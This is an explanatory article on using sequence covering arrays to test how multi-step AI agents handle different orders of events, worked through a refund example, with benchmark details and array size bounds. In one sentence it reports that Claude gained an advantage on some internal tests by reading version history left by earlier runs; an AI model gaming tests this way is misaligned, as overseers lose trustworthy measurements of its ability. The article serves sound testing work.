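# Covering orderings of events when testing multi-step AI agents

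## Agents, events and the order in which things happen

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps. It calls a tool, reads the result, and picks its next step based on what it has read so far. While it works, search results come back, users change their minds, or someone edits a record in a database. These events can happen in many different orders, and an agent that handles one order correctly may fail on another. To find such failures without running every order, software testers can use a sequence covering array, a small set of test orders that together put every group of, say, three events in every possible relative order.

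### What an agent consists of

The model only produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the model writes a structured call to a tool, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation, and only then does the model continue. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that any test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model together. This matters a good deal for questions of order, because the harness strongly influences what the model reads and when.

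The environment state is everything the agent's actions can change and its later steps can read, such as files and database rows. The trajectory is the full step-by-step record of one run. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) captures trajectories with ordinary software tracing, which logs the start and end time of every model call, tool call and memory access so that a tester can recover the order of events afterwards. The trajectory and the state can be inconsistent. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has issued a refund when it never called the refund tool.

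### A refund in six events

Customer service is a common setting for agent tests. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), the agent works for an online shop whose database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can reach the database only through tools, and a second language model plays the customer. (Sierra's *τ³-Bench* has since extended the benchmark to large collections of company documents and to voice calls.) The shop's written policy often specifies the order of steps. The agent must establish who the customer is before it does anything else, even if the customer has already supplied an account number. Before changing an order, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes.

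Suppose a customer of a similar shop has returned a $180 coffee grinder and wants a refund. The card she paid with has expired, so the shop will post a cheque. Cheques go out at five o'clock, and until then the agent can amend or hold the one it has prepared. The shop's software forwards every refund request over $150 to a manager as soon as the customer makes it. The agent starts three lookups at once, and six things happen before five o'clock.

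| Event | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Identity check returns | The customer is the account holder |
| Payment record returns | She paid $180 with a card that has since expired |
| Stock record returns | The grinder is back in the warehouse |
| Customer changes the address | She has moved, and gives the new address |
| Policy notice arrives | A refund that changes after approval needs a second approval |
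| Manager approves | "Approved" |

These events can happen in any order because none has to wait for another. If they happen in the order shown in the table, the request already has the new address when the manager looks at it, so the approval covers that address and the agent can release the cheque.

In another ordering, only the manager's approval moves. It arrives after the identity check, the payment record and the stock record, but before the address change and the policy notice. Every message has the same wording, but "Approved" now refers to a request with the old address, so the agent should hold the cheque and ask the manager again. An agent that only looks for an approval somewhere in its history will change the address and send the money to a place no manager has seen, which is what someone who had broken into the customer's account would want.

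The position of the policy notice may also matter. If it arrives between the approval and the address change, the agent knows the rule before it needs it. If it arrives last, the agent has probably already amended the cheque and has to reverse that step, which looks harder.

A change in behaviour between two orders is sometimes correct. Here the two orders call for different actions, and the careless agent fails because it does the same thing in both. With other pairs of events, the order should not matter. For example, the cheque should be the same whether the payment record or the stock record comes back first.

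### Why nobody runs all the orders

Any of the six events can come first, any of the remaining five second, and so on, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orders. In general, *n* events have *n*! ("*n* factorial") orders. This number grows very fast, and ten events already have 3,628,800 orders.

Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, counted 720 possible orders for six connection and start-up steps on a piece of factory equipment. Operators carry out the steps by hand, and a single system test of this sort can take hours. Operators may be told to follow a particular order, but they make mistakes. The equipment should therefore respond correctly and safely in all 720 cases, according to *Testing Event Sequences*, a page by NIST, the US standards institute where the method originated.

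Agent runs are quicker than that, but one run per order isn't enough, because the same agent can behave differently on two runs with the same order. If a run takes two minutes and a tester wants five runs of each order, testing every order of six events takes five days of machine time, and testing every order of ten events takes about 69 years. Running many copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost.

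### Arrival order, call order and task order

The refund example is about arrival order, the order in which events reach the agent. A tester could also mean the order in which the agent calls its tools, or in which tasks run one after another in the same environment. The tester has a different amount of control over each.

Many benchmarks leave little room to vary the order in which events arrive. The retail policy in *τ-bench* limits the agent to one tool call at a time. In the follow-up benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the agent's instructions let it either write to the user or call a tool in each turn, but not both. So most events are responses to the agent's last action.

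Agents in actual use no longer always follow this pattern. Many harnesses run several tool calls at once. Some return the results in the order of the calls, while others pass each one on as soon as its tool finishes, so a slow server can change what the model reads first. Moafi and Vashagh (2026), who describe both designs in *ChronosAttack*, also found that order alone can change which option a model picks. In the latest programming tools, users can also steer an agent with new instructions while it is still reasoning, as Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*.

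If the harness allows it, a tester can often set arrival order by scheduling events on a clock. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated smartphone where emails and messages arrive whether or not the agent does anything. Each event has a fixed time or a time relative to another event, and the harness inserts any waiting notifications into the model's context before each model call. The clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a slow model may be two steps behind a fast one when the same email arrives. A fixed timetable therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed order relative to the agent's own actions. If two events fall between the same two model calls, the model receives both at once, in the order they appear in the prompt.

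The other approach ties events to the agent's progress. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) study a main agent that hands parts of a task to subagents and keeps working while they run. Natural arrival times are hard to reproduce, so a controller holds back each subagent's result until some condition is true, for example until the main agent has received a particular earlier result. The controller adds at most one new result to each request to the model, then gives the main agent up to four responses, by default, before the next result can follow. The cases are similar to the refund. In one, the agent is negotiating a purchase, and an outdated offer arrives after it has saved a new agreement at $42. In another, a message that a piece of work is complete arrives a second time, after the agent has integrated that work. If a condition stays unmet for too long, the controller releases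 the result anyway to avoid a deadlock, and logs that it did so. A tester who wanted exact orders would have to check that log and discard the runs where this happened.

The agent chooses the order of its calls, and in the refund shop it could look up the stock and the payment in either order. Anthropic advises against tests that require one exact sequence of tool calls, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer didn't foresee, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives much the same advice for complex tasks. Some tasks do restrict the order, though. Of the 555 customer-service tasks that Banerjee and colleagues built, 164 have explicit ordering constraints, and a refund before the identity check would break nearly any shop's policy. A tester can check such rules in the trajectory afterwards, but setting the call order in advance would take away the decision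 being tested.

Feng and colleagues observe that when an agent issues several calls in one turn, existing interfaces often leave it unclear in what order the calls will run. *ToolSandbox* (2024), another benchmark, resolves this in the way least favorable to the agent. Its test phone must have cellular service switched on before it can send a text message, and if an agent requests both actions in parallel, the environment ensures that the calls conflict.

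Task order matters whenever one task leaves behind state that affects the next. For ordinary software tests, *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) distinguishes a "victim", which passes alone but fails after another test has polluted their shared state, from a "brittle" test, which fails alone and passes only if an earlier test has set up the state it needs. Agent benchmarks usually reset the environment between tasks to prevent such dependence, and *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents, requires every environment to provide a reset. Leftover state can also help an agent unfairly. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

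Deployed agents are often not reset between tasks. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran up to 40 tasks in a single session, carrying over the conversation and the agent's files. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and later tasks reused the script and its limit. Across all runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit like this, and 86.7% of the time with scripts that checked they had fetched everything. That comparison is observational, so the scripts may not account for the whole gap. Testers can order tasks fairly freely, but only if each task remains possible after the ones before it. In one part of the benchmark, 95 of the 160 tasks fitted into such sequences.

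Of the three, arrival order fits a sequence covering array most naturally. The tester can impose it in a suitable harness, and in a case like the refund each event happens exactly once.

### What a test has to settle

A test case is one task with defined inputs and criteria for success. For the refund, the inputs are the customer's request, the starting contents of the database, and one of the 720 orderings of events.

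The test oracle is the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed. *τ-bench* compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer the information she needed. A rule that checks final states can miss a skipped step. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CXBench* with two agents that file identical bank disputes, although one agent skipped a notice that the regulations required.

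Repeat variation is the difference between runs of the same agent under the same conditions. Banerjee and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash through their 555 tasks several times. It passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks changed result between those rounds, with 15 going from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. So if a refund fails once under one order and succeeds once under another, that is only weak evidence that the order made the difference.

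Ordinary testing samples runs as they occur or replays recorded ones. In the refund shop, the three lookups might take under a second and the manager's approval an hour. Most customers who change their address will have done so by then. A thousand such runs might include only a handful in which the approval comes before the address change, and many of the 720 orders would never occur. A designed set of orders deliberately includes the rare ones.

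Kuhn and colleagues argue that a small set of orders could be enough to test event-driven software, because a failure often depends only on whether one event has happened before another, whatever happens in between, and a single long order tests many such pairs at once. It's less obvious that this carries over to a language model. The agent has to be sensitive to order, its failures have to depend on only a few events, and the tester has to be able to impose the orders and recognise a failure despite variation between repeated runs. The question is whether, under those conditions, a small designed set of orders can expose failures that ordinary sampled runs miss.

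## What a sequence covering array is and what it guarantees

Each row of a sequence covering array is one test that includes every event exactly once, in some order. Kuhn and colleagues define an array of strength *t* as a set of such rows in which every possible order of any *t* events appears in at least one row. The *t* events don't have to be next to each other. With six events labelled a to f, the row a d c f b e contains the order d, b, e, because d comes before b and b comes before e.

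A *t*-way order is one particular order of *t* chosen events. Six events have 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 3-way orders, and every row contains 20 of them, one for each way of choosing three events out of six. A few rows can therefore cover many of the 3-way orders.

Chee, Colbourn and colleagues (2013), in *Sequence Covering Arrays*, give the same definition in terms of positions. If *p*(*x*) is the position of event *x* in a row, the row covers the *t*-way order (*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ) when *p*(*x*₁) < *p*(*x*₂) < … < *p*(*x*ₜ). The array has strength *t* if each *t*-way order has at least one row that covers it. An array of strength 3 also has strength 2, since every 2-way order is part of some 3-way order.

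### The smallest arrays

A strength-2 array needs two tests, however many events there are. The tester writes the events down in any order and then in reverse, for example a b c d and d c b a, so every pair of events appears in both orders. A single test isn't enough because it shows each pair in only one order.

For strength 3 the minimum is six tests, since three events have six orders and each test shows one of them. Kuhn and colleagues give an array for four events that needs no more than that:

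| Test | Order of all four events | Order of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a d b c | a b c |
| 2 | b a c d | b a c |
| 3 | b d c a | b c a |
| 4 | c a b d | c a b |
| 5 | c d b a | c b a |
| 6 | d a c b | a c b |

The right-hand column contains all six orders of a, b and c, and the same check works for the other three choices of three events. Four events have 24 3-way orders, and the six tests contain four each, 6 × 4 = 24 in total, so every order occurs exactly once. *Shattering k-sets with Permutations* (Johnson and Wickes, 2021) calls such a set a perfect family. At strength 3, perfect families don't exist for five or more events, so larger arrays always repeat some orders.

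### Ten tests for the refund

NIST publishes a ten-test array of strength 3 for six events. Below, its letters stand for the six events of the refund: identity check (a), payment record (b), stock record (c), address change (d), policy notice (e) and manager's approval (f).

| Test | Order in which the events reach the agent | Order of address, notice and approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | identity, payment, stock, address, notice, approval | address, notice, approval |
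| 2 | approval, notice, address, stock, payment, identity | approval, notice, address |
| 3 | address, notice, approval, identity, payment, stock | address, notice, approval |
| 4 | stock, payment, identity, approval, notice, address | approval, notice, address |
| 5 | payment, approval, identity, address, stock, notice | approval, address, notice |
| 6 | notice, stock, address, identity, approval, payment | notice, address, approval |
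| 7 | identity, notice, approval, stock, payment, address | notice, approval, address |
| 8 | address, payment, stock, approval, notice, identity | address, approval, notice |
| 9 | stock, notice, identity, address, payment, approval | notice, address, approval |
| 10 | approval, payment, address, identity, notice, stock | approval, address, notice |

The array contains all six orders of the address change, the notice and the approval. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Methods for Interoperability Testing Using Event Sequences*, trace a different set of three events through the same array. In the refund example, those events would be the payment record, the address change and the notice, whose six orders appear in tests 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8.

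Suppose the agent follows the second-approval rule once it has read the notice, but never goes back to a cheque it has already amended. It sends money to an unapproved address only if the approval comes first, the address change next and the notice last. Tests 5 and 10 contain that order, with other events in between, so the agent fails both. It would pass tests 1 and 2, which on their own form an array of strength 2. Test 2 puts the approval before the address change, but the notice arrives between them, so the agent follows the rule.

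If the agent behaves consistently, the eight tests it passes help to find the cause. Tests 5 and 10 have eight 3-way orders in common, and four of those also occur in tests that the agent passed. That leaves four suspects:

- approval, address, notice
- approval, identity, notice
- payment, identity, stock
- payment, address, stock

An eleventh test with the order stock, identity, approval, address, notice, payment contains the first of these and none of the others. If the agent fails it too, the tester has found the cause of the failure.

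The multiplicity of a *t*-way order is the number of tests that contain it. The order (approval, address, notice) has multiplicity two, while (notice, approval, address) occurs only in test 7, so its multiplicity is one. No 3-way order occurs more than three times in this array. The ten tests contain 200 3-way orders, counting repeats, but only 120 distinct orders need to be covered. Chee and colleagues report arrays that cover all 3-way orders of six events in eight tests.

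### How the greedy algorithm builds an array

For strength 3 and above, Kuhn and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which looks for the best next test at each step and never revises an earlier choice.

1. List every *t*-way order and mark all of them as uncovered.
2. Generate a fixed number of random orders of all the events, as candidates for the next test.
3. Score each candidate by the number of uncovered *t*-way orders it contains.
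4. Add the candidate with the highest score to the array, and mark its *t*-way orders as covered.
5. If any *t*-way orders are still uncovered, add the reverse of that test as well, and mark its orders.
6. Go back to step 2 until nothing is left uncovered.

In the ten-test array each even-numbered test is the reverse of the one before it. Counting the new orders in each pair shows how the list shrinks:

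| Tests | New 3-way orders in each test | Still uncovered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 and 4 | 18 | 44 |
| 5 and 6 | 10 | 24 |
| 7 and 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 and 10 | 4 | 0 |

The early tests do most of the work, and the last pair is there for only eight orders.

A random ordering of all the events covers, on average, a sixth of the three-event orders still uncovered, because any three events are equally likely to appear in each of their six possible orders. At least one possible test must do as well as this average, but a small random pool might not contain it. Chee and colleagues guarantee such a test by inserting the events one at a time. For each place where the next event could go, their algorithm calculates how many uncovered orders a random completion of the test would cover on average, and it chooses the place with the highest average. That average never falls as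 more events are inserted, so the finished test covers at least a sixth of the orders that were still uncovered.

Adding the reverse saves a search, because the reverse covers as many new orders as the test it came from. Suppose the array so far consists of complete pairs, each test with its reverse, and a new test contains x, y, z for the first time. The order z, y, x must also be new, since any earlier test containing it would have had a partner containing x, y, z. The new test has these three events in only one order, so it doesn't contain z, y, x, but its reverse does. The same argument applies to every other new order in the test, so the two counts are equal.

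The reverse is therefore as good a next test as any in the pool, but choosing a good next test each time doesn't always produce the smallest array. Chee and colleagues ran their algorithm with and without automatically adding reverses. At strength 3, it consistently produced smaller arrays without this step (eight tests instead of ten for six events). They call this perplexing and offer no explanation. At strength 5, adding reverses automatically helped.

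Reversed pairs also make an array easier to check by hand. Furedi (1996), in *Scrambling Permutations and Entropy of Hypergraphs*, observes that if, for any three events, each one falls between the other two in some test, then adding the reverse of every test gives every 3-way order. Of the three crucial events in the refund array, the notice falls between the other two in test 1, the address change in test 5 and the approval in test 7. The reverses of those tests, tests 2, 6 and 8, supply the other three orders.

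Mathematicians had already studied these arrays for decades as completely scrambling sets of permutations, although Kuhn and colleagues believed that nobody in computer science or mathematics had discussed them before. The subject goes back to Dushnik's *Concerning a certain set of arrangements* (1950), which has a weaker requirement, that each of any *k* elements comes before the others in some arrangement. Spencer's *Minimal Scrambling Sets of Simple Orders*, from RAND, reverses this condition, so that each element must be the "largest" of the *k* in some order. Spencer also studied the full requirement, that any *k* elements appear in all *k*! orders, and Furedi credits him with early bounds on the number of permutations needed.

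A tester who borrows a table from this literature should check whether its rows list events or positions. Chee and colleagues explain that a row in a scrambling set lists the position of each event, while a row in a sequence covering array lists the events in order. A valid table can miss some orders if it is read the wrong way. In their example with eight rows and five events, one 3-way order would never occur.

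### Latin squares and other kinds of coverage

Before they had sequence covering arrays, the testers of the military system that prompted this work used Latin squares, a design from agricultural experiments in which each event stands in each position exactly once. Kuhn and colleagues give this one for four events:

| Test | Order of all four events | Order of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c d | a b c |
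| 2 | d a b c | a b c |
| 3 | c d a b | c a b |
| 4 | b c d a | b c a |

A four-event Latin square in which each row is a rotation of the one above covers every 2-way order, but it uses four tests where two would be enough. At strength 3, it covers only 12 of the 24 orders. The events a, b and c appear only as a b c, c a b or b c a, never as a c b, b a c or c b a, and the same goes for the other trios. A Latin square that didn't rotate could do somewhat better, but it could never cover more than 16, because each of its four tests covers four 3-way orders.

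A Latin square puts every event in every position, which a sequence covering array doesn't guarantee. In the six-test array for four events, event a never comes third. In the refund array, the identity check never comes second or fifth. With more events, more of these placements are missing. Kuhn and colleagues' array for 80 events has only 42 tests, so at least 38 of the events never come first.

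This was harmless for the military system, because its behaviour didn't depend on whether two events were adjacent or on the step at which an event occurred. But a language model might give extra weight to whatever it read first or last, and covering relative orders won't reliably expose such a position effect. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) offers a more flexible approach, in which a set of automata specifies what the tests must cover. An automaton is a simple machine that reads a sequence and sorts it into a class, and it can recognise "the approval came last" as easily as "the approval came before the address change".

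Coverage measures designed for agents usually count something other than event orderings. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that the agent called at least once during testing, so tests that call three of ten tools score 0.30. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents a multi-agent system as a graph and counts the agents the tests reach, the permitted and forbidden tool connections they exercise, and the handovers between agents they trigger. These measures are useful, but a single refund run could call every tool the shop has without testing what happens when the approval arrives early.

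### Five premises for testing agents

The definition of a sequence covering array only concerns lists of symbols. To get from there to a claim about an agent's failures, a tester needs five premises:

1. The agent's outcomes depend on the order of events.
2. A failure needs only *t* events, or fewer, in a particular relative order, wherever they stand and whatever comes between them.
3. The tester can impose every order in the array.
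4. The tester can recognise the failure.
5. The failure shows whenever its order occurs.

If all five hold, running each test in the array once will expose every order-dependent failure of the agent on that task. Each such failure depends on a particular order of at most *t* events, and at least one test contains that order. When the tester runs that test, the events arrive as planned, the failure happens and the test oracle catches it. So if the agent passes all ten refund tests, no order of three or fewer of the six events makes it fail.

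This conclusion is strong, but it applies only to one customer's request, one starting database and one wording of each message. It also doesn't give a failure rate. If an agent fails two of the ten tests, that doesn't mean it fails 20% of customers, because the array doesn't reflect how often each order happens.

Mercan and Yilmaz (2016), in *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write that the justification for this family of methods holds "under certain assumptions". This qualification matters a lot for agents, and the five premises can fail in different ways.

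If order makes no difference to the outcome, the guarantee still holds but is worthless, because there are no order-dependent failures to find. The ten tests amount to running the same test ten times. A tester would learn more by varying the customer's request.

**If a failure needs more than *t* events**, the array may miss it. Suppose a better agent ignores any approval that arrives before the identity check, and asks the manager to approve again once everything is in. It fails only if the identity check, the approval, the address change and the notice come in that order. In tests 5 and 10 the approval arrives before the identity check, so the agent asks again and passes. It also passes the other eight tests. But it still fails when the three lookups come back first, followed by the approval, the address change and the notice, which is probably how the problem would arise in a real shop.

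Any array of ten tests would miss most 4-way orders of six events. There are 360 such orders and each test contains 15, so ten tests can cover at most 150. The guarantee still holds for failures that depend only on the relative order of three or fewer events. It can also fail when a failure depends on position, since a test can put the crucial events in the right relative order but in the wrong places.

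**If the tester can't impose an order**, the guarantee covers only the orders that actually occurred. This doesn't matter if the missing orders are also impossible in real use, for example because a tool can't return a result before the agent calls it. The definition in *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* (2016) requires a set of schedules to cover only the admissible orders, which are those that respect the rules about which events must precede others. The tool described in NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* similarly lets a tester forbid one event from preceding another, though this usually adds a few tests.

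A tester loses useful coverage when the harness fails to deliver an order of events that can happen to customers. For example, if the agent in test 7 closes the case before the address change arrives, the tester loses the only test in which the notice comes first, then the approval, then the address change. Mercan and Yilmaz discuss a related problem called masking, in which an invalid test prevents the valid combinations inside it from being tested. After the runs, a tester should therefore recount the coverage from the trajectories rather than rely on the planned array.

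**If the tester can't recognise the failure**, the array still triggers it, but it goes unnoticed. This is an easy mistake to make with the refund because the correct action depends on the order of events. In tests 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9, the approval covers the new address and the agent should release the cheque. In the other five, it should hold the cheque and ask again. An oracle that requires a released cheque in every test would pass the careless agent and fail the careful one. Kohl and colleagues check agents with assertions, which are conditions that a program verifies. A suitable assertion here might be that no cheque goes out if the address has changed since the last approval. That rule would catch the unsafe payments in all ten tests, although the tester would need another to catch an agent that never pays anybody.

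**If the failure shows only some of the time**, the array is no longer certain to expose it. Suppose the agent sends the cheque to the unapproved address in 30% of the runs in which approval, address and notice arrive in that order. Two tests contain that order, so one run of the whole array has a 51% chance of exposing the failure, provided the runs are independent. If a failure with the same 30% rate depends on the order notice, approval, address, which only one test contains, the chance is 30%. The array still tests every 3-way order at least once, but passing every test no longer rules out such failures.

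Kohl and colleagues make runs reproducible by replacing the model with a mock, a stand-in that gives prepared responses. The fifth premise then holds again for faults in the harness, such as a program that drops a late message. But the mock doesn't read the events, so tests with it can't show whether the real model would misunderstand an early approval.

If each test is run only once, an intermittent failure can look the same as one that depends on an extra event, because in both cases the agent fails one test containing a given 3-way order and passes another containing the same order. Repeating the two tests can distinguish them. If the agent always fails one and always passes the other, the difference isn't due to chance and probably comes from a further event or a position effect. If both tests give mixed results, the array needs more runs before a pass means much.

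## How many tests are needed as events are added

At strength 3, covering the refund's six events takes ten tests with NIST's array, or eight with a better one. Real cases often include more events, such as a fraud alert, a courier's scan or a second change of address. Each extra event multiplies the number of possible orders, but the number of tests rises far more slowly. The number of tests becomes a problem mainly when the tester raises the strength, for example from 3 to 4.

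### Sizes of known arrays

NIST generated the arrays in its library in October 2009 with a simple greedy program, and acknowledges that others have found smaller ones since. The table compares NIST's sizes with the smallest that Chee and colleagues reported in 2013, including those for arrays built by other researchers.

| Events | Strength 3, NIST | Strength 3, smallest | Strength 4, NIST | Strength 4, smallest | Strength 5, smallest |
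|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 29 | 24 | 120 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 38 | 24 | 120 |
| 10 | 14 | 9 | 72 | 55 | 318 |
| 20 | 22 | 12 | 134 | 92 | 582 |
| 30 | 26 | 14 | 166 | 113 | 748 |
| 40 | 32 | 15 | 198 | 128 | none built |
| 80 | 42 | 17 | 264 | 168 | none built |

NIST's list for strength 4 stops at 60 events. For 80 events, Chee and colleagues report that the same greedy method produces 264 tests.

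For up to about 25 events at strength 3, the smallest arrays came from answer set programming, in which a programmer writes the conditions an array must meet and a general-purpose solver searches for one. For larger numbers of events, a direct construction by Tarui gives smaller arrays without any search. It needs 14 tests for 35 events, 16 for 70 and 18 for 126. At strength 4, Chee and colleagues' greedy algorithm produced most of the smallest known arrays. At strength 5 they stopped at 30 events, because with 40 their program would have had to track 78,960,960 orders.

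Their most striking result at strength 3 covers 80 events in 17 tests by combining an 8-test array for 8 events with a 9-test array for 10 events. They arrange the 80 events in a grid with 8 rows and 10 columns. In the first 8 tests, the events in each row stay together, and the 8-event array determines the order of the rows. In the other 9 tests, the events in each column stay together, and the 10-event array determines the order of the columns.

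Any three events in three different rows appear in all six orders during the first 8 tests, and any three in three different columns do so during the other 9. The remaining sets of three form an L, with two events sharing a row and two sharing a column. To cover these, the construction runs some rows and columns backwards, following a pattern of arrows attached to the two small arrays. It multiplies the numbers of events (8 × 10 = 80) but only adds the numbers of tests (8 + 9 = 17). The same method covers 288 events in 21 tests.

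Later work has improved on some of the 2013 sizes. In *DEO*, Younis (2020) builds arrays by adding one event at a time instead of one test at a time. Younis reports smaller arrays than earlier programs in most comparisons, including some new records, and reaches strength 7. Torres-Jimenez and colleagues published *New upper bounds for sequence covering arrays using a 3-stage approach* in 2022. A tester who needs a large array should therefore treat the sizes in the table as certainly possible but not necessarily the smallest, and look for a smaller array before running the tests.

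### Why arrays of a certain size must exist

Spencer's upper bound on the size of an array can be proved without constructing one. Suppose a tester draws *N* tests independently at random, with all *n*! orders equally likely. Each test contains a given 3-way order with probability 1/6, so all *N* tests miss it with probability (5/6)ᴺ.

Ten events have 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 3-way orders. A random test has a 1/6 chance of covering any given one, so *N* random tests miss an average of 720 × (5/6)ᴺ. This average is 1.02 after 36 tests and 0.85 after 37. Since each set of tests misses a whole number of orders, an average below one means that at least one set of 37 tests misses none. That set is a sequence covering array.

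The same calculation works at any strength. There are *n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *t* + 1) *t*-way orders, and a random test contains each of them with probability 1/*t*!. An array of *N* tests must exist whenever

*N* > ln(*n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *t* + 1)) / ln(*t*!/(*t*! − 1)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For ten events this gives:

| Strength | Orders to cover | Chance that a random test contains a given order | Tests guaranteed to be enough | Smallest array in 2013 |
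|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 720 | 1/6 | 37 | 9 |
| 4 | 5,040 | 1/24 | 201 | 55 |
| 5 | 30,240 | 1/120 | 1,233 | 318 |

In each row, the guarantee gives about four times as many tests as are needed. Most of that gap comes from choosing the tests at random, and very little comes from the arithmetic behind the guarantee. *Shattering Thresholds for Random Systems of Sets, Words, and Permutations* (2013) finds that when the number of events, *n*, is large, random tests start to cover every 3-way order at about 3 ln *n* / ln(6/5) tests, which is nearly the same formula as the guarantee. Random testing takes this many tests because the later ones mostly repeat orders that earlier ones have already covered.

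Choosing each test deliberately improves the guarantee a little. The next test can always cover at least a sixth of the missing 3-way orders, rounded up to a whole number, so with 500 missing it can cover at least 84. Ten events have 720 3-way orders, and Chee and colleagues use this bound to show that 30 tests are enough to cover them all. In practice their algorithm needs only 12, because the tests it picks usually cover much more than a sixth of the missing orders.

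Adding events requires few extra tests because every test contains the same fraction of the *t*-way orders, one in *t*!, no matter how many events there are. Going from 10 events to 80 raises the number of 3-way orders from 720 to 492,960, but each random test still covers about a sixth of the orders not yet covered. The number of tests guaranteed to be enough rises from 37 to 72. Raising the strength does reduce the fraction, from one in 6 for 3-way orders to one in 24 for 4-way orders and one in 120 for 5-way orders.

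### Why they can't be much smaller

To show that strength 3 often takes more than the minimum of six tests, Chee and colleagues turn an array into a table of 0s and 1s. They choose one event as a reference. In each test, every other event gets a 0 if it comes before the reference and a 1 if it comes after. With the six-test array for four events, and a as the reference, the table looks like this:

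| Test | Order | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a d b c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | b a c d | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | b d c a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | c a b d | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | c d b a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | d a c b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For any two columns, say b and c, the order b a c puts a 0 under b and a 1 under c, and the order c a b does the reverse. Two orders, b c a and c b a, put a 0 under both, and the other two, a b c and a c b, put a 1 under both. Since the array contains all six orders, 0,1 and 1,0 each appear at least once in the two columns, and 0,0 and 1,1 each appear at least twice. A table in which every pair of columns contains all four combinations is a pairwise covering array, which software testers already use to try every pair of on-off settings.

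This is enough to show that the refund needs at least seven tests at strength 3. Its six events give one reference and five columns. With only six tests, no combination can appear more often than required, so every two columns must show 0,1 and 1,0 exactly once each and 0,0 and 1,1 exactly twice each. Gentle, Horsley and Wanless (2024), in *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture*, found by computer that at most four columns can satisfy this in six rows. The eight-test array is therefore at most one test larger than necessary.

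For large numbers of events, a cruder count is enough to prove that the number of tests grows at least logarithmically. No two columns can be identical, because no test would then have 0 in the first and 1 in the second. *N* tests allow only 2ᴺ different columns of 0s and 1s, so *n* − 1 can't exceed 2ᴺ, and *N* must be at least log₂(*n* − 1).

A sharper version uses Sperner's theorem, which limits how many sets a collection can have if none contains another. Each column corresponds to the set of tests where it has a 1. No column's set contains another's, because each pair of columns includes both 0,1 and 1,0. Swapping every 0 and 1 gives another *n* − 1 sets, which can be added to the collection because each pair also includes 0,0 and 1,1. The collection then has 2(*n* − 1) sets, or 158 for 80 events. Sperner's theorem allows at most 126 sets with nine tests, so 80 events need at least ten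 tests. The 17-test array for 80 events may therefore be larger than necessary, but by at most seven tests.

The conversion to 0s and 1s throws away some information. Four columns do fit into six rows, even though five events need seven tests.

At strength 4, the argument starts with two reference events, p and q, and groups the tests by which of them comes first. Within each group, every other event comes before both references, between them or after both, so the table has three symbols instead of two. Any two columns must show all nine combinations, and the three in which the symbols match must appear twice. That takes at least 12 rows in each group, so at least 4! = 24 tests altogether.

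With seven events, each group has five columns. Gentle and colleagues found that 12 tests allow at most four columns, so each group needs at least 13 tests and the whole array at least 26. The smallest array that Chee and colleagues list for this case has 38 tests. At strength 5 there are three references and six groups, and for nine events the same method gives a minimum of 126 tests, compared with an array of 282. The number of groups, (*t* − 2)!, is one reason the size of arrays grows factorially.

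### Logarithmic in events, factorial in strength

For a fixed strength *t* and a large number of events *n*, Radhakrishnan proved a lower bound of roughly (*t* − 1)! ln *n* on the size of the smallest array. Spencer's random argument gives an upper bound of roughly *t* · *t*! ln *n*. The upper bound is *t*² times the lower one, which is 9 times at strength 3 and 25 times at strength 5.

The bounds for strength 3 are much closer. Johnson and Wickes credit Furedi with the best lower bound, about 1.39 log₂ *n*, and Tarui with the best upper bound, 2 log₂ *n* plus a much smaller term. In the long run, doubling the number of events therefore adds between about 1.4 and 2 tests to the smallest array. For higher strengths, no one had found an explicit construction that matches the growth rate of the random argument when Johnson and Wickes wrote in 2023. Chee and colleagues' algorithm does stay within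 that rate, but it has to calculate each test in turn.

These formulas describe growth and are a poor guide to small test suites. For ten events, Radhakrishnan's full formula gives minimums of 6, 16 and 60 tests at strengths 3, 4 and 5, which are no higher than the trivial minimums of 6, 24 and 120.

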